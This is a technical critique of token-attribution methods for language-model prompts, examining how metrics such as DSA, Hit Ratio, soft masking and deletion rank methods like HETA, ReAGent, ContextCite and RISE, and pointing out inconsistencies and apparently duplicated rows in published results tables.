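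Suppose the story has 100 tokens, and each gets a meaningless score of either 0.02 or −0.02 at random. Two labelled tokens score 0.75 each, for a total of 1.5, and the rest of the science passage scores zero. Each labelled token then scores more than 37 times as high as any token of the story in absolute value. The DSA depends on what happens to the negative scores:

| Rule for negative scores | Story's total | DSA |
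|---|---|---|
| Take absolute values | 2.0 | −0.14 |
| Set negative scores to zero | About 1.0 | About 0.20 |
| Keep the signs | Usually between −0.2 and 0.2 | Usually between 0.76 and 1.31 |

Noise in signed token scores mostly cancels when the scores are summed, but it accumulates if absolute values are taken first. With a 400-token story, taking absolute values would give a DSA of −0.68, even though the labelled tokens score the same as before. Integrated Gradients could therefore get a negative DSA despite a correct ranking, if the story is long and absolute values are used.

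Methods that trace answers back to training documents have a similar problem, because a few relevant tokens can be lost among many irrelevant ones. In one example from *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, a document containing the relevant fact ranked 582nd out of 1,000 when the gradients came from log-probabilities, and first when they came from log-odds.

That remedy wouldn't apply directly to prompts. The gradient of a log-probability equals the gradient of the log-odds times $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the token being predicted. In a training document, every token has its own $p$, so the factor shrinks some scores more than others. A prompt has only one target token, so at any one point the factor is the same for every score and cancels when the scores are scaled to sum to one. For Integrated Gradients, the factor varies along the path, so using log-odds could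 make some difference. Counting only the highest scores in each passage would address the noise more directly.

### Why TDD-backward should do well here

The order of the passages should help TDD-backward, which starts from the end of the prompt and adds the question first, then the science passage, and finally the story. By the time it adds the story, the evidence is already included, so there should be little left to attribute to the story.

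In the earlier example, adding the photosynthesis sentence raised the probability of "leaves" by 0.35, and adding the village sentence lowered it by 0.01. If the labelled words accounted for all of the 0.35, signed scores would give a DSA of 1.06, far above a published value of −0.31 on GPT-J.

Noise is again a possible reason. A net change of −0.01 can be the sum of many small rises and falls, which are more likely because TDD-backward repeatedly gives the model a story that starts mid-sentence. If 100 story tokens each moved the probability up or down by 0.005 on average, the absolute changes would total 0.5, more than the 0.35 on the labelled words, and the DSA would be −0.18.

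The choice of target token is another possible reason for scores below zero. If the model is about to begin its answer with "The", the question alone may be enough to predict that, so neither passage will change the probability much and the measured differences will be mostly noise. The choice of alternative token could matter too. Pramanik and colleagues criticise TDD for being sensitive to this choice, but they don't name the alternative they used.

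Running the dataset with the passages swapped would help distinguish these explanations. If attention rollout scores low because of the passage order, its DSA should rise sharply. If Integrated Gradients and TDD-backward score low because of noise over a long story, their scores should change much less. A removal test on both versions would show whether the model itself used the passages differently.

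### ContextCite's sentence scores

Pramanik and colleagues describe ContextCite as limited to whole sentences, so they presumably ran it that way and spread each sentence's score evenly over its tokens. A method used this way can't get a high DSA. If the labels covered 18% of the science passage evenly, the method would score only 0.18 even with all of its mass on that passage for every prompt.

Small weights on several story sentences can then make the result negative. Suppose the story has five 20-token sentences, each with a weight of 0.1, and the evidence is one 15-token sentence with a weight of 1, in which two tokens have labels. ContextCite has given the right sentence ten times the weight of any other. Yet the DSA is −0.24 if each sentence's weight is divided among its tokens, and −0.32 if every token gets the full weight of its sentence.

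ContextCite still has the highest DSA of the five methods, possibly because its LASSO penalty removes much of the noise that other methods add up over the story.

If Pramanik and colleagues did use sentence scores, the negative DSA mostly reflects how finely ContextCite divided the text. Sentence scores can't pick out "leaves" from the words around it, and no experiment is needed to show that. Because DSA counts labelled tokens, running ContextCite on words, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues did, would have been a fairer comparison.

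### The puzzle of hidden-state matching

The dataset seems very well suited to hidden-state matching. The science passage always contains the correct answer word for word, and Pramanik and colleagues say the method works well mainly for verbatim answers. Paraphrasing, which they describe as the method's main weakness, therefore can't explain its score of −0.25 on GPT-J.

Converting similarities to mass could explain the negative scores. Hidden states of different words often point in broadly similar directions, so unrelated words can have a high cosine similarity. In the running example, suppose the answer "leaves" has a similarity of 0.95 with "leaves" in the passage, 0.70 with "Photosynthesis" and 0.60 with each of the other 26 words. The two labelled words rank first, but their similarities total only 1.65, while those of the 15 words in the village sentence total 9.0. The DSA is therefore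 −0.43, barely above the uniform baseline of −0.46.

Subtracting 0.60 from every similarity would leave mass only on the two labelled words and raise the DSA to 1. The original method avoids the issue because it finds the best match and doesn't add up the rest. Pramanik and colleagues mention that it uses thresholds that differ between layers. A suitable threshold would have removed the background similarity, so either the thresholds were too low or the DSA calculation didn't apply them.

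Using the wrong target token could also lower the DSA. If the answer begins with "The", the most similar prompt token may well be the "The" that opens the village sentence. I think background similarity is the more likely explanation, because it would lower the DSA on every prompt, including those where the model answers "leaves". Publishing how often a labelled token had the highest similarity would show which explanation is right.

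### Scores above 1

HETA's scores are never negative, so its DSA should never exceed 1, but its lowest DSA in the main comparison is 4.25. Signed scores can produce DSA values above 1, as in the examples for Integrated Gradients and TDD-backward, but they can't explain HETA's values. They can't explain ReAGent's either, because its softmax makes every score positive.

Forgetting to scale the scores wouldn't explain all of these values. ReAGent's scores and those of HETA's gate already sum to one over the prompt, so without further scaling the labelled tokens' scores could total at most 1. Yet ReAGent's DSA is 3.60 on GPT-J and the gate's is 2.21. Some other operation must have enlarged these numbers, unless they are wrong.

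The published scores may have been multiplied by a constant. The constant would have to be at least 5.1 to bring HETA's 5.10 on Llama-3.1-70B down to 1 or less. If the same constant applied throughout the table, attention rollout's unscaled score on GPT-J would be between −0.09 and 0, rather than −0.44. Under the even-spread assumption, at least 77% of its mass would then be on the science passage, instead of 47%. If the published values were percentages, HETA's 4.80 would be 0.048, and all ten methods would score close to zero.

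Adding or subtracting a constant can't be the whole explanation, because it wouldn't change the difference in DSA between two methods. DSA runs from −1 to 1 for methods with non-negative scores, so two such methods can differ by at most 2, but HETA and attention rollout differ by 5.24 on GPT-J. If the calculation included a shift as well as a multiplication, the zero point would have moved and the minus signs would be meaningless.

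Another possible normalization is to divide each prompt's scores by the largest one, and HETA's illustrations offer some evidence for it. Pramanik and colleagues highlight words that score at least 0.5, and for the target "slice" they highlight three words, "pizza", "cut" and "knife". At most two words could reach 0.5 if the scores summed to one. With the largest score set to 1, a DSA of 4.80 is possible only if the prompts average at least 4.8 labelled tokens. The answers average 2.3 tokens, so the labels would have to include a fair number of supporting words.

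This scale would also change what the negative values mean. Uniform scores would give every token a 1, so 18 labelled tokens and a 100-token story would produce a DSA of −82. A DSA of −0.44 would then be far better than the uniform result.

The two halves of the table may also come from different calculations. All five negative values fit the published definition, but none of the five positive values do, and there is a wide gap between the two groups. A mixture of scales could produce this pattern, though the pattern doesn't prove that the scales are mixed. If they are, the table can't show that the upper five methods are better than the lower five.

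The HETA paper doesn't explain the scale, and the earlier workshop version by Pramanik and colleagues has the same ten rows of numbers under the same definition. HETA's reproducibility statement describes scripts that regenerate every table. Calculating DSA from the raw scores of even one prompt would be enough to identify the rule.

### Disagreements between the tables

HETA's own DSA values also vary from one part of the paper to another. The default version, with a low-rank Hessian and windows, is the natural one to compare with the main results:

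| Model | Main comparison | Runtime tests, full HETA | Runtime tests, default version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 4.80 | 4.70 | 4.52 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.10 | 5.10 | 4.96 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 4.25 | 4.85 | 4.63 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.65 | 4.40 | 4.26 |

The default version's scores never match the main comparison. Full HETA's score matches on Llama-3.1-70B and comes close on GPT-J, but on Phi-3-Medium the two scores differ by 0.60. Variation between runs is unlikely to be the cause, because the reported standard deviations are under 0.2 for the main comparison and under 0.05 for the Phi-3-Medium runtime test. Phi-3-Medium has the lowest DSA of the four models in the main comparison but the second highest in the runtime tests. The lower-compute versions don't explain this, because they all score above 4.25 on that model.

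The runtime tests used different prompt lengths, which could account for some of the differences. A bigger problem is that the datasets, as Pramanik and colleagues describe them, lack what is needed to calculate DSA. They list LongRA, TellMeWhy and WikiBio. TellMeWhy contains questions about why characters in short stories act as they do, and in WikiBio, models continue biographies. Neither is described as having a science passage with labels or an unrelated story. LongRA does have distractors, but the paper describes no labelled tokens for it.

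The most likely explanation is that the DSA column came from the curated dataset and the description left this out. The ablation is similarly ambiguous because its caption mentions an average over all datasets, while the text assigns DSA to the curated one. If the DSA column did come from the curated dataset, the runtime figures are a second measurement of the same thing, and the gap on Phi-3-Medium needs explaining.

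The decoding tests also contain an odd result. Attention rollout depends only on the prompt when the target is the first token of the answer, so changing the temperature shouldn't affect its DSA. Yet the published change is between 2.1% and 2.9%, depending on the model. This could happen if Pramanik and colleagues added the generated token to the prompt before calculating the scores, but they don't describe doing so.

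None of these disagreements is large enough to change the order of the methods. On Phi-3-Medium, HETA leads ReAGent by 0.90 in the main comparison and would lead by 1.50 with HETA's higher score. But the 0.60 gap between the two HETA measurements is larger than the spread of the five negative scores on that model, which range from −0.52 to −0.18.

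## Whether other tests give the same ranking

Pramanik and colleagues also compared the ten methods using soft masking, deletion and agreement with the labels for the whole answer. HETA comes first on every test, but the size of its lead and the order of the other nine methods vary.

The table lists the methods by their DSA on GPT-J. Higher is better in every column. Soft-NC tests the effect of masking mainly the highest-scoring tokens, and Soft-NS tests the effect of leaving them mostly unmasked. Span-F1 measures agreement with the labels and is averaged over four models, while the other columns are for GPT-J.

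| Method | Soft-NC, LongRA | Soft-NC, TellMeWhy | Soft-NC, WikiBio | Soft-NS, LongRA | Span-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HETA | 10.3 | 9.2 | 3.80 | 2.31 | 0.81 |
| ReAGent | 1.68 | 1.45 | 1.22 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| SEA-CoT | 1.54 | 1.30 | 1.10 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Progressive Inference | 1.35 | 1.12 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| fAML | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.21 | −0.10 | 0.56 |
| ContextCite | 1.42 | 1.46 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
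| Hidden-state matching (PML) | 2.05 | 1.68 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| TDD-backward | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.11 | −0.12 | 0.54 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.87 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Attention rollout | 0.41 | 0.25 | 1.91 | −0.01 | 0.38 |

### Soft masking

ReAGent ranks second in Soft-NC only on Llama-3.1-70B, although Pramanik and colleagues write that it "consistently ranks second". On GPT-J, it ranks sixth on TellMeWhy, fifth on WikiBio and fourth on LongRA, where hidden-state matching and Integrated Gradients rank higher.

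Other methods change rank more. fAML ranks fifth in DSA but last in Soft-NC on LongRA and TellMeWhy. Attention rollout has the lowest DSA but ranks second on WikiBio, where HETA's lead shrinks from about fivefold to twofold.

With HETA excluded, the rank correlation between DSA and Soft-NC on GPT-J is 0.13 on LongRA, −0.27 on TellMeWhy and −0.30 on WikiBio, so a method's DSA is almost no help in predicting its Soft-NC on that model. On Llama-3.1-70B the two rankings are nearly the same, with correlations of 0.97, 0.88 and 0.97. Some of the disagreement on GPT-J could come from the data, because DSA and Soft-NC use different prompts.

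The fivefold lead is also hard to interpret because these numbers aren't raw Soft-NC values. They are probably logarithms of each method's Soft-NC divided by that of random attributions, as Zhao and Shan's are. On that scale, all five methods with negative DSA had better Soft-NC than random attributions on all three datasets with GPT-J.

With natural logarithms, however, 10.3 would mean a score about 30,000 times that of random attributions. The Hellinger distance behind Soft-NC never exceeds 1, so random masking would have to shift the predictions by less than 1/30,000, which is very hard to believe. Zhao and Shan's own average of 5.40 for ReAGent on LongRA is also doubtful, though less so, because it implies a ratio of about 220.

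### Rows that match an earlier paper

Five of the GPT-J rows for soft masking match numbers that Zhao and Shan published in 2024 as averages over six GPT and OPT models. All 30 values agree to rounding, but four of the five rows carry a different method's name:

| Row for GPT-J in the HETA paper | Matching row in the ReAGent paper | Soft-NC on LongRA |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients | 1.87 and 1.865 |
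| ContextCite | Input-times-gradient | 1.42 and 1.423 |
| TDD-backward | Gradient SHAP | 1.10 and 1.101 |
| Attention rollout | LIME | 0.41 and 0.412 |
| fAML | Attention rollout | 0.21 and 0.209 |

Five LongRA rows for Llama-3.1-70B also match Zhao and Shan's averages for OPT-6.7B, a model about a tenth of the size. In the HETA paper, attention rollout on Llama-3.1-70B has a Soft-NC of exactly −1.48 on all three datasets, which would be unlikely for three separate measurements. Four methods (fAML, Progressive Inference, SEA-CoT and ReAGent) each have the same values for Phi-3-Medium as for Qwen2.5-3B in all six columns.

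The cause of these matches is unknown. Until someone explains them, the rows are poor evidence about the methods named in them. This applies equally to the near-perfect agreement on Llama-3.1-70B and the disagreement on GPT-J. If the names in the ReAGent paper are correct, fAML's position is no longer odd, because its low Soft-NC would actually be the score for attention rollout, which also has the lowest DSA.

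Zhao and Shan measured a Soft-NC of 5.48 for ReAGent on LongRA with GPT-J, but Pramanik and colleagues list 1.68 in the HETA paper. With the higher figure, HETA's lead would be a little under twofold, compared with sixfold in their table. They write that HETA beats ReAGent, "the next best method", by more than a factor of two, which is closer to the smaller lead.

### Agreement with the labels

Span-F1 ranks the methods in almost the same order as DSA. Only hidden-state matching and TDD-backward swap places. Of the paper's other tests, Span-F1 agrees most closely with DSA, as one might expect, since both use the same 2,000 prompts and the same labels.

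The gaps between methods differ between Span-F1 and DSA. fAML and ContextCite have DSA values with opposite signs, but their Span-F1 scores differ by 0.01, well within the reported variation of up to 0.05. The Span-F1 results show no sign of a break between the methods with DSA above zero and those below it.

In the same comparison, Pramanik and colleagues report four other measures of accuracy and usefulness, all of which rank the ten methods in the same order as Span-F1. A fifth measure, stability under different text-generation settings, gives the same order except that fAML ranks ahead of Progressive Inference. Two of the first four measures test whether the scores are useful. In one, a fact-checking task, Pramanik and colleagues masked the 60% of tokens with the lowest scores before the model judged a claim. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points with HETA, 2.0 with ReAGent, 1.3 with fAML, 1.2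 with ContextCite and 0.5 with attention rollout. In the other, where the model calls external tools, they passed on only the top-scoring tokens, and gains ranged from 4.1 points for HETA to 0.6 for attention rollout.

Every method with a negative DSA still helped a little. It is less certain how much of that help came from the scores, because the comparison doesn't include masking tokens at random.

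### Deletion

The deletion results are for GPT-J on LongRA, the same model and dataset as the first Soft-NC column. They include GiLOT (2024), which uses optimal transport and has no published DSA.

| Method | AOPC, deletion | MoRF | LeRF | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HETA | 0.60 | 44.0 | 40.2 | 10.3 |
| GiLOT | 0.59 | 43.1 | 41.3 | not given |
| ReAGent | 0.57 | 42.6 | 41.9 | 1.68 |
| ContextCite | 0.54 | 41.7 | 42.5 | 1.42 |
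| Attention rollout | 0.53 | 41.3 | 42.9 | 0.41 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.52 | 40.8 | 43.2 | 1.87 |

Integrated Gradients beats ReAGent on Soft-NC but comes last on deletion. The data can't explain the difference here, so it must come from the metrics or from errors in the numbers. HETA's lead also nearly disappears. Its AOPC is 15% higher than that of Integrated Gradients but only 0.01 higher than GiLOT's, and the reported variation between runs is up to 0.04.

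A difference in scaling between HETA and the other methods could explain why HETA has a large lead on both soft measures and a small one on deletion. Huang and Chan found that higher average scores alone can raise both Soft-NC and Soft-NS. Deletion avoids this flaw because it removes the same number of tokens for every method. The average LongRA prompt has 36 tokens, so Soft-NC masks about one token's worth of text if a method's scores sum to one, but about 11 if the largest score is set to 1 and the average is 0.3. Pramanik and colleagues don't publish the average scores needed to settle whether scaling explains HETA's lead. When Huang and Chan held the amount of text equal, no method dominated on the corrected Soft-NS.

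Pramanik and colleagues define MoRF as the area under the probability curve when the most relevant tokens are deleted first, and count higher values as better. But a good ranking should make that area small, so their scoring makes sense only if the MoRF and LeRF columns measure the fall in probability instead. If they do, deleting the top tokens first lowered the probability less than deleting the bottom tokens first for ContextCite, attention rollout and Integrated Gradients, and reversing their rankings would have improved them. This is hard to reconcile with Zhao and Shan's finding, on the same kind of prompt with GPT-2 medium, that the top tokens from Integrated Gradients nearly always included the evidence word.

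### A message hidden in irrelevant text

Zhang and colleagues designed a test that shares DSA's basic idea but differs in nearly every detail. After a system prompt with general instructions, they place a long passage of unrelated text, such as news articles or encyclopedia entries, and insert one sentence into it: "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'." The prompt ends with a request for the password and the words "Your answer is:", so the target token should be "Yin".

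The keywords are meant to be so rare that the model can't have learned the answer in training. "Yin" is an ordinary word, but no training text should connect it with Hagazin, an invented place. The researchers check that the model answers correctly before they score any attributions. They also place the message at different points, from 10% to 90% of the way through the text, and average the results.

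The metric is the Hit Ratio, the share of attribution mass on the parts of the prompt that should matter:

$$\text{Hit Ratio} = \frac{\text{score of system prompt} + \text{score of secret message} + \text{score of question}}{\text{total score of the prompt}}.$$

For a method that gives every token the same score, the Hit Ratio is the fraction of the prompt's tokens in those three parts. On Llama-2-7B this is 7.5% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens, so the three parts come to 75 tokens. The results on that model, in per cent, are:

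| Method | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform scores | 7.50 | 3.75 | 2.50 | 1.88 |
| Gradient norm | 11.49 | 8.21 | 4.44 | 2.28 |
| Input-times-gradient | 12.20 | 4.44 | 3.49 | 1.68 |
| TDD | 15.57 | 10.83 | 7.29 | 3.37 |
| TokenSHAP | 17.73 | 14.82 | 9.91 | 5.24 |
| AtMan | 19.94 | 16.69 | 12.67 | 4.34 |
| AT2 | 21.15 | 18.27 | 12.28 | 6.62 |
| ABO | 41.75 | 31.72 | 25.54 | 18.83 |

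TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values by sampling sets of tokens, and AtMan changes the attention to individual tokens and measures the effect. Attention Bias Optimization (ABO) is the researchers' own method.

Every older method puts at least 78% of its mass on irrelevant text at every length in the table. At 4,000 tokens, input-times-gradient does worse than uniform scores. The tests with 10,000 tokens used two other models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. The best Hit Ratios among the six older methods in these tests were 5.6% and 5.0%, so all six put more than 94% of their mass on irrelevant text.

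### Longer prompts and misplaced mass

Zhang and colleagues describe these results as a collapse in accuracy at long contexts. In terms of total mass it is one. But the relevant text stays at about 75 tokens while the irrelevant text grows, so the Hit Ratio, like DSA, would fall even if nothing else changed. Dividing the average score of a relevant token by the average score of an irrelevant one separates the two effects. For AT2 on Mistral-7B-Instruct, the published averages imply:

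| Prompt length | Uniform baseline | AT2's Hit Ratio | Relevant token's score relative to an irrelevant one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.2% | 20.4% | 3.3 times |
| 3,000 | 2.4% | 14.4% | 6.8 times |
| 5,000 | 1.44% | 10.0% | 7.6 times |
| 10,000 | 0.72% | 5.6% | 8.2 times |

The relevant tokens stand out more as the prompt gets longer, even though their share of the total falls. The same holds for all seven methods on this model when comparing 1,000-token prompts with 10,000-token ones. On Llama-2-7B, AT2's ratio rises from 3.3 to 5.7, then drops back to 3.7 at 4,000 tokens, close to that model's maximum prompt length.

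Which number matters depends on how the scores are used. At 10,000 tokens, adding up scores by passage will be badly misleading. The highest-scoring tokens may still be reliable, but the Hit Ratio can't be used to check whether they are in the message.

In a heat map of AT2's scores for a 1,000-token prompt, much of the misplaced mass falls on common function words and punctuation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing methods fail to distinguish tokens that dominate the attention pattern from tokens that cause the answer. That explanation fits AT2, which computes its scores from attention weights, and the attention sinks described earlier. It is a less natural explanation for gradient norms, and the published heat map covers only AT2.

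They also assume that the irrelevant text has no influence on the answer. Hundreds of tokens of unrelated prose could well lower the probability of "Yin" a little by making the message harder to pick out, and a faithful method should then give that prose some score. Deleting the irrelevant text and measuring the change would show how large this effect is, but it is unlikely to justify giving the prose four-fifths of the mass.

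### How far ahead ABO is

Zhang and colleagues state that ABO improves accuracy by 10% to 30%. In their tables, ABO leads the next-best method by 7.5 to 24.9 percentage points, depending on the model and the prompt length. It still assigns 55% to 85% of its attribution to the wrong parts of the prompt. ABO generally keeps its lead when the password has several tokens. For example, on Llama-2-7B with 3,000-token prompts, ABO falls from 25.5% to 21.5% and AT2 from 12.3% to 5.5%. All results are averages of three runs without error bars, so a difference of a point or two between the older methods means little, but ABO's lead is too large and too consistent to be chance.

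ABO ranks first, and the order of the other methods again depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues used four methods to edit prompts for Mistral-7B-Instruct. In one test, they blanked out the tokens most responsible for toxic words and measured the toxicity of the continuation. In another, they replaced the highest-scoring token of a neutral prompt with the word "negative" and counted how many continuations became negative.

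| Method | Hit Ratio, 1,000 tokens | Toxicity after editing (lower is better) | Negative continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | not applicable | 0.53 | 53.6% |
| ABO | 45.3% | 0.24 | 89.7% |
| AT2 | 20.4% | 0.28 | 69.3% |
| TokenSHAP | 15.5% | 0.41 | 80.2% |
| TDD | 13.3% | 0.36 | 75.4% |

AT2 is second on the Hit Ratio and on toxicity but last at making text negative. TokenSHAP beats TDD on the Hit Ratio and loses to it on toxicity. One group ran all these tests on the same methods and the same model, so differences in implementation are unlikely to explain the differences in ranking. The tasks measure different things, since the sentiment test depends entirely on the top token while the Hit Ratio counts every token.

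### The Hit Ratio and DSA, term by term

Both metrics scale the scores to sum to one and add up the mass on text that should matter. They disagree on which text that is:

| | Hit Ratio | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that earn credit | Every token of the system prompt, message and question | Labelled tokens of the science passage |
| Other words in the evidence | Full credit | No credit |
| The question | Earns credit | Left out before scaling |
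| Mass on irrelevant text | Lowers the credited share | Lowers the credited share and is also subtracted |
| Range, with non-negative scores | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| Uniform baseline | Published for every length | Not published, and usually negative |
| Position of the evidence | Varies | Always after the distractor |
| Check that the answer is correct | Yes | None described |

How the question is treated makes the largest difference. In the printed example, the message has 17 tokens and the question 19, which leaves about 39 of the 75 credited tokens for the system prompt. A method could get a perfect Hit Ratio by putting all its mass on "Your answer is:" and none on the password. AT2's 21% might be mostly on the message or mostly on the instructions, and the published figures don't separate them. DSA avoids this problem by leaving the question out.

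The same scores can therefore look good on one metric and bad on the other. Suppose a method puts 50% of its mass on the question in the running example, 10% on "leaves", 10% on unlabelled photosynthesis words and 30% on the village sentence. Its Hit Ratio is 70%. DSA counts only the two passages, which hold half of the mass, so their shares double. "Leaves" then has 0.20 and the village sentence 0.60, which gives a DSA of 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.40. With an 11-word question, uniform scores would get a Hit Ratio of 62% and a DSA of −0.46, so the method is only slightly better than uniform on both metrics.

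A bias towards the opening words also affects the two tests in opposite ways. An attention sink on the first word of the story lowers DSA, but a sink on the first word in the hidden-message test raises the score, because that prompt opens with the system prompt.

The two tests cover few of the same methods, so their rankings provide little confirmation of each other. Zhang and colleagues did not test HETA or ReAGent. They tested TDD but did not say which version. They also tested attention rollout, which appears in a chart but not in their tables of results.

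Their results do put a limit on what DSA would be on their prompts. Treat the secret message as the evidence, and leave out the system prompt and the question. If no score is negative and $h$ is the Hit Ratio, then

$$\mathrm{DSA} \le 2h - 1,$$

with equality only when all the credited mass is on labelled tokens of the message. A positive DSA would need a Hit Ratio above 50%, and no method reached that at 1,000 tokens or more. ABO's DSA on Llama-2-7B could be at most −0.17 at 1,000 tokens and −0.62 at 4,000, although it scores the average relevant token about 9 and 12 times as high as the average irrelevant one.

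## When the model could answer without the sentence

DSA assumes that the attribution should go to the sentence containing the answer. This assumption is safe only if the model needed that sentence. The model may not have needed it if the prompt gives the same information twice, or if the model learned the fact in training. In either case, a faithful method may score the sentence close to zero.

### Two copies of one sentence

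We can remove the village sentence from the running example and include the photosynthesis sentence twice. We assume that "leaves" still has a probability of 0.84 with the photosynthesis sentence and 0.50 without it, and that a second copy makes no difference. Deleting either copy leaves the probability at 0.84, so leave-one-out gives both copies a score of zero, but deleting both lowers the log-probability by 0.52.

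Other ways of measuring the effect on the log-probability give other scores:

| Measure | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one copy and keep the other | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Add one copy to a prompt that has neither | 0.52 | 0.52 |

TDD-backward, which adds text from the end of the prompt, would give all the credit to the second copy. ContextCite without its penalty would give each copy a weight of 0.83 in log-odds. Its linear model would predict that deleting one copy makes "leaves" less likely, but here it doesn't.

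The first row of the table measures whether each copy was necessary, and the last measures whether it would have been enough by itself. The zeros are correct because neither copy was necessary. They mislead only if someone reads them as proof that the model didn't use the information.

Repetition also affects DSA. If a method divided its mass equally between two occurrences of "leaves" and only one had a label, its DSA would be 0.5 instead of 1.

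### RISE

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose a method for prompts with repeated text. They call it Redundancy-Insensitive Scoring of Explanation (RISE). It divides the prompt into units, such as an instruction, a retrieved passage or the question, and scores each by the information it adds to all the others:

$$\Delta_i = I(C_i; T \mid C_{\setminus i}), \qquad \mathrm{RISE}(C_i) = \frac{\Delta_i}{\sum_j \Delta_j + \varepsilon}.$$

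Here $C_i$ is a unit, $C_{\setminus i}$ is the rest of the prompt, $T$ is the next token, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. $I$ is conditional mutual information, which measures how much $C_i$ improves a prediction of $T$ that already uses the rest of the prompt. It equals the average KL divergence between the predictions with and without $C_i$, so the scores are never negative and estimating them requires a collection of prompts.

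Sengupta and colleagues illustrate the aim with directions to a café. One person says to turn left and a second repeats the advice, so the first should get the credit and the second almost none. But the formula cannot give the first speaker more credit than the second. By their own corollary, two exact copies both get zero, as in leave-one-out.

This corollary contradicts another of their results, that adding redundant text doesn't change the scores of the existing units. Adding a copy of the photosynthesis sentence would lower the original's score from a positive number to zero.

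They tested RISE with GPT-2 on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. They duplicated, paraphrased or reordered parts of each prompt and scored only the cases where the model's output stayed the same. Rank stability is the rank correlation between the scores before and after the change. Dup-Split measures how far the attribution spreads over repeated units, and lower is better. The results for 20 examples were:

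| Method | Rank stability | Overlap of top five units | Dup-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Perturbation | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| RISE | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

RISE was the least stable of the three, although the abstract describes its explanations as "significantly more stable" than those of perturbation methods. Attention also outperformed it on Dup-Split. Sengupta and colleagues reply that RISE is designed to move credit away from repeated text. But their test counts any change in the scores as instability when the output stays the same, so their reply is inconsistent with their own criterion.

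In a second set of results, RISE has a stability of 0.74 for duplication, 0.69 for paraphrasing and 0.72 for reordering, with Dup-Split values between 0.06 and 0.10. No average of these can produce 0.31 or 0.50, so either the two sets come from different calculations or one is wrong.

In another GPT-2 test, with 30 prompts, Sengupta and colleagues removed the two highest-scoring units and then the two lowest-scoring ones, and compared the effects on the answer's likelihood. The difference was 3.79 for both RISE and leave-one-out, each with a standard deviation of 5.48. The two methods' results for overlapping passages also matched to four decimal places. RISE was probably the same as leave-one-out in this test, as the definition would suggest.

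The extension to groups of units is more useful. Deleting the two photosynthesis sentences together, as one unit, reveals the full effect of 0.52. This requires knowing in advance which units overlap, which is easy for exact copies and harder for paraphrases.

### Knowledge in the weights

A fact stored in the model's weights acts like another copy of the sentence, one that remains when the sentence is deleted from the prompt. Trinh and colleagues studied this by comparing attribution scores before and after teaching models new material.

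Their dataset, WMDP-Cyber++, has 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. WMDP comes with two collections of documents, a "retain" corpus and a "forget" corpus. Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the first and kept the second out of the fine-tuning. They then built a context for each question:

1. Split both collections into passages of 500 tokens.
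2. Search each collection for the ten passages closest to the question and its correct answer.
3. Have GPT-4o rate the relevance of these passages from 0 to 10, and keep the best three from each collection.
4. Shuffle the six passages and have GPT-4o join them into one document without adding or dropping facts.

Three segments of each context therefore come from text the fine-tuned model has seen, and three from text it has not. Trinh and colleagues call the first kind "in-weight" and the second "in-context".

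Fine-tuning raised no-context accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% on Llama 3 8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% on Qwen3-8B. The labels are less certain than these figures, because the original models may have read some of the "in-context" documents in pre-training.

### Four metrics

The base-model context attribution score (BCS) uses the model before fine-tuning. It tests the $k$ segments that a method scores highest by measuring accuracy with no context, with the full context, with only those segments and with everything else:

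$$\mathrm{Util} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{top-}k\text{ only}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{none}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \mathrm{RmI} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{top-}k\text{ removed}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{none}}},$$

$$\mathrm{BCS} = \sqrt{\mathrm{Util}\cdot\mathrm{RmI}}.$$

Suppose accuracy is 50% with no context and 70% with the full context. If accuracy is 66% with only the top three segments and 60% with those segments removed, then Util is 0.8, RmI is 0.5 and BCS is 0.63. In the two-copy example, the top-ranked copy would have a high Util but an RmI of zero, so its BCS would be zero.

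Cross-model context attribution consistency (CAC) compares a method's ranking of the segments before and after fine-tuning. It uses rank-biased overlap (RBO), which gives the top of the list the most weight:

$$\mathrm{CAC} = \mathrm{RBO}(\pi_{\text{base}}, \pi_{\text{fine-tuned}}; \rho), \qquad \mathrm{RBO} = (1-\rho)\sum_{d\ge 1}\rho^{\,d-1}A_d.$$

$A_d$ is the fraction of the top $d$ segments that the two rankings share. With the main setting of $\rho = 0.5$, half of the weight goes to whether both rankings have the same top segment.

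The attribution preservation score (APS) combines the first two metrics, so that a method can't do well by being consistently wrong:

$$\mathrm{APS} = \frac{2\cdot\mathrm{BCS}\cdot\mathrm{CAC}}{\mathrm{BCS}+\mathrm{CAC}}.$$

Source separation precision (SSP) tests whether the scores reveal where the model's knowledge came from. It uses only questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly without context and the original model gets wrong. Let $R$ be this set of questions and $k_i$ the number of segments for question $i$:

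$$\mathrm{SSP} = \frac{\sum_{i\in R}\sum_{j=1}^{k_i}\mathbf{1}[\text{predicted source}_{ij} = \text{true source}_{ij}]}{\sum_{i\in R}k_i}.$$

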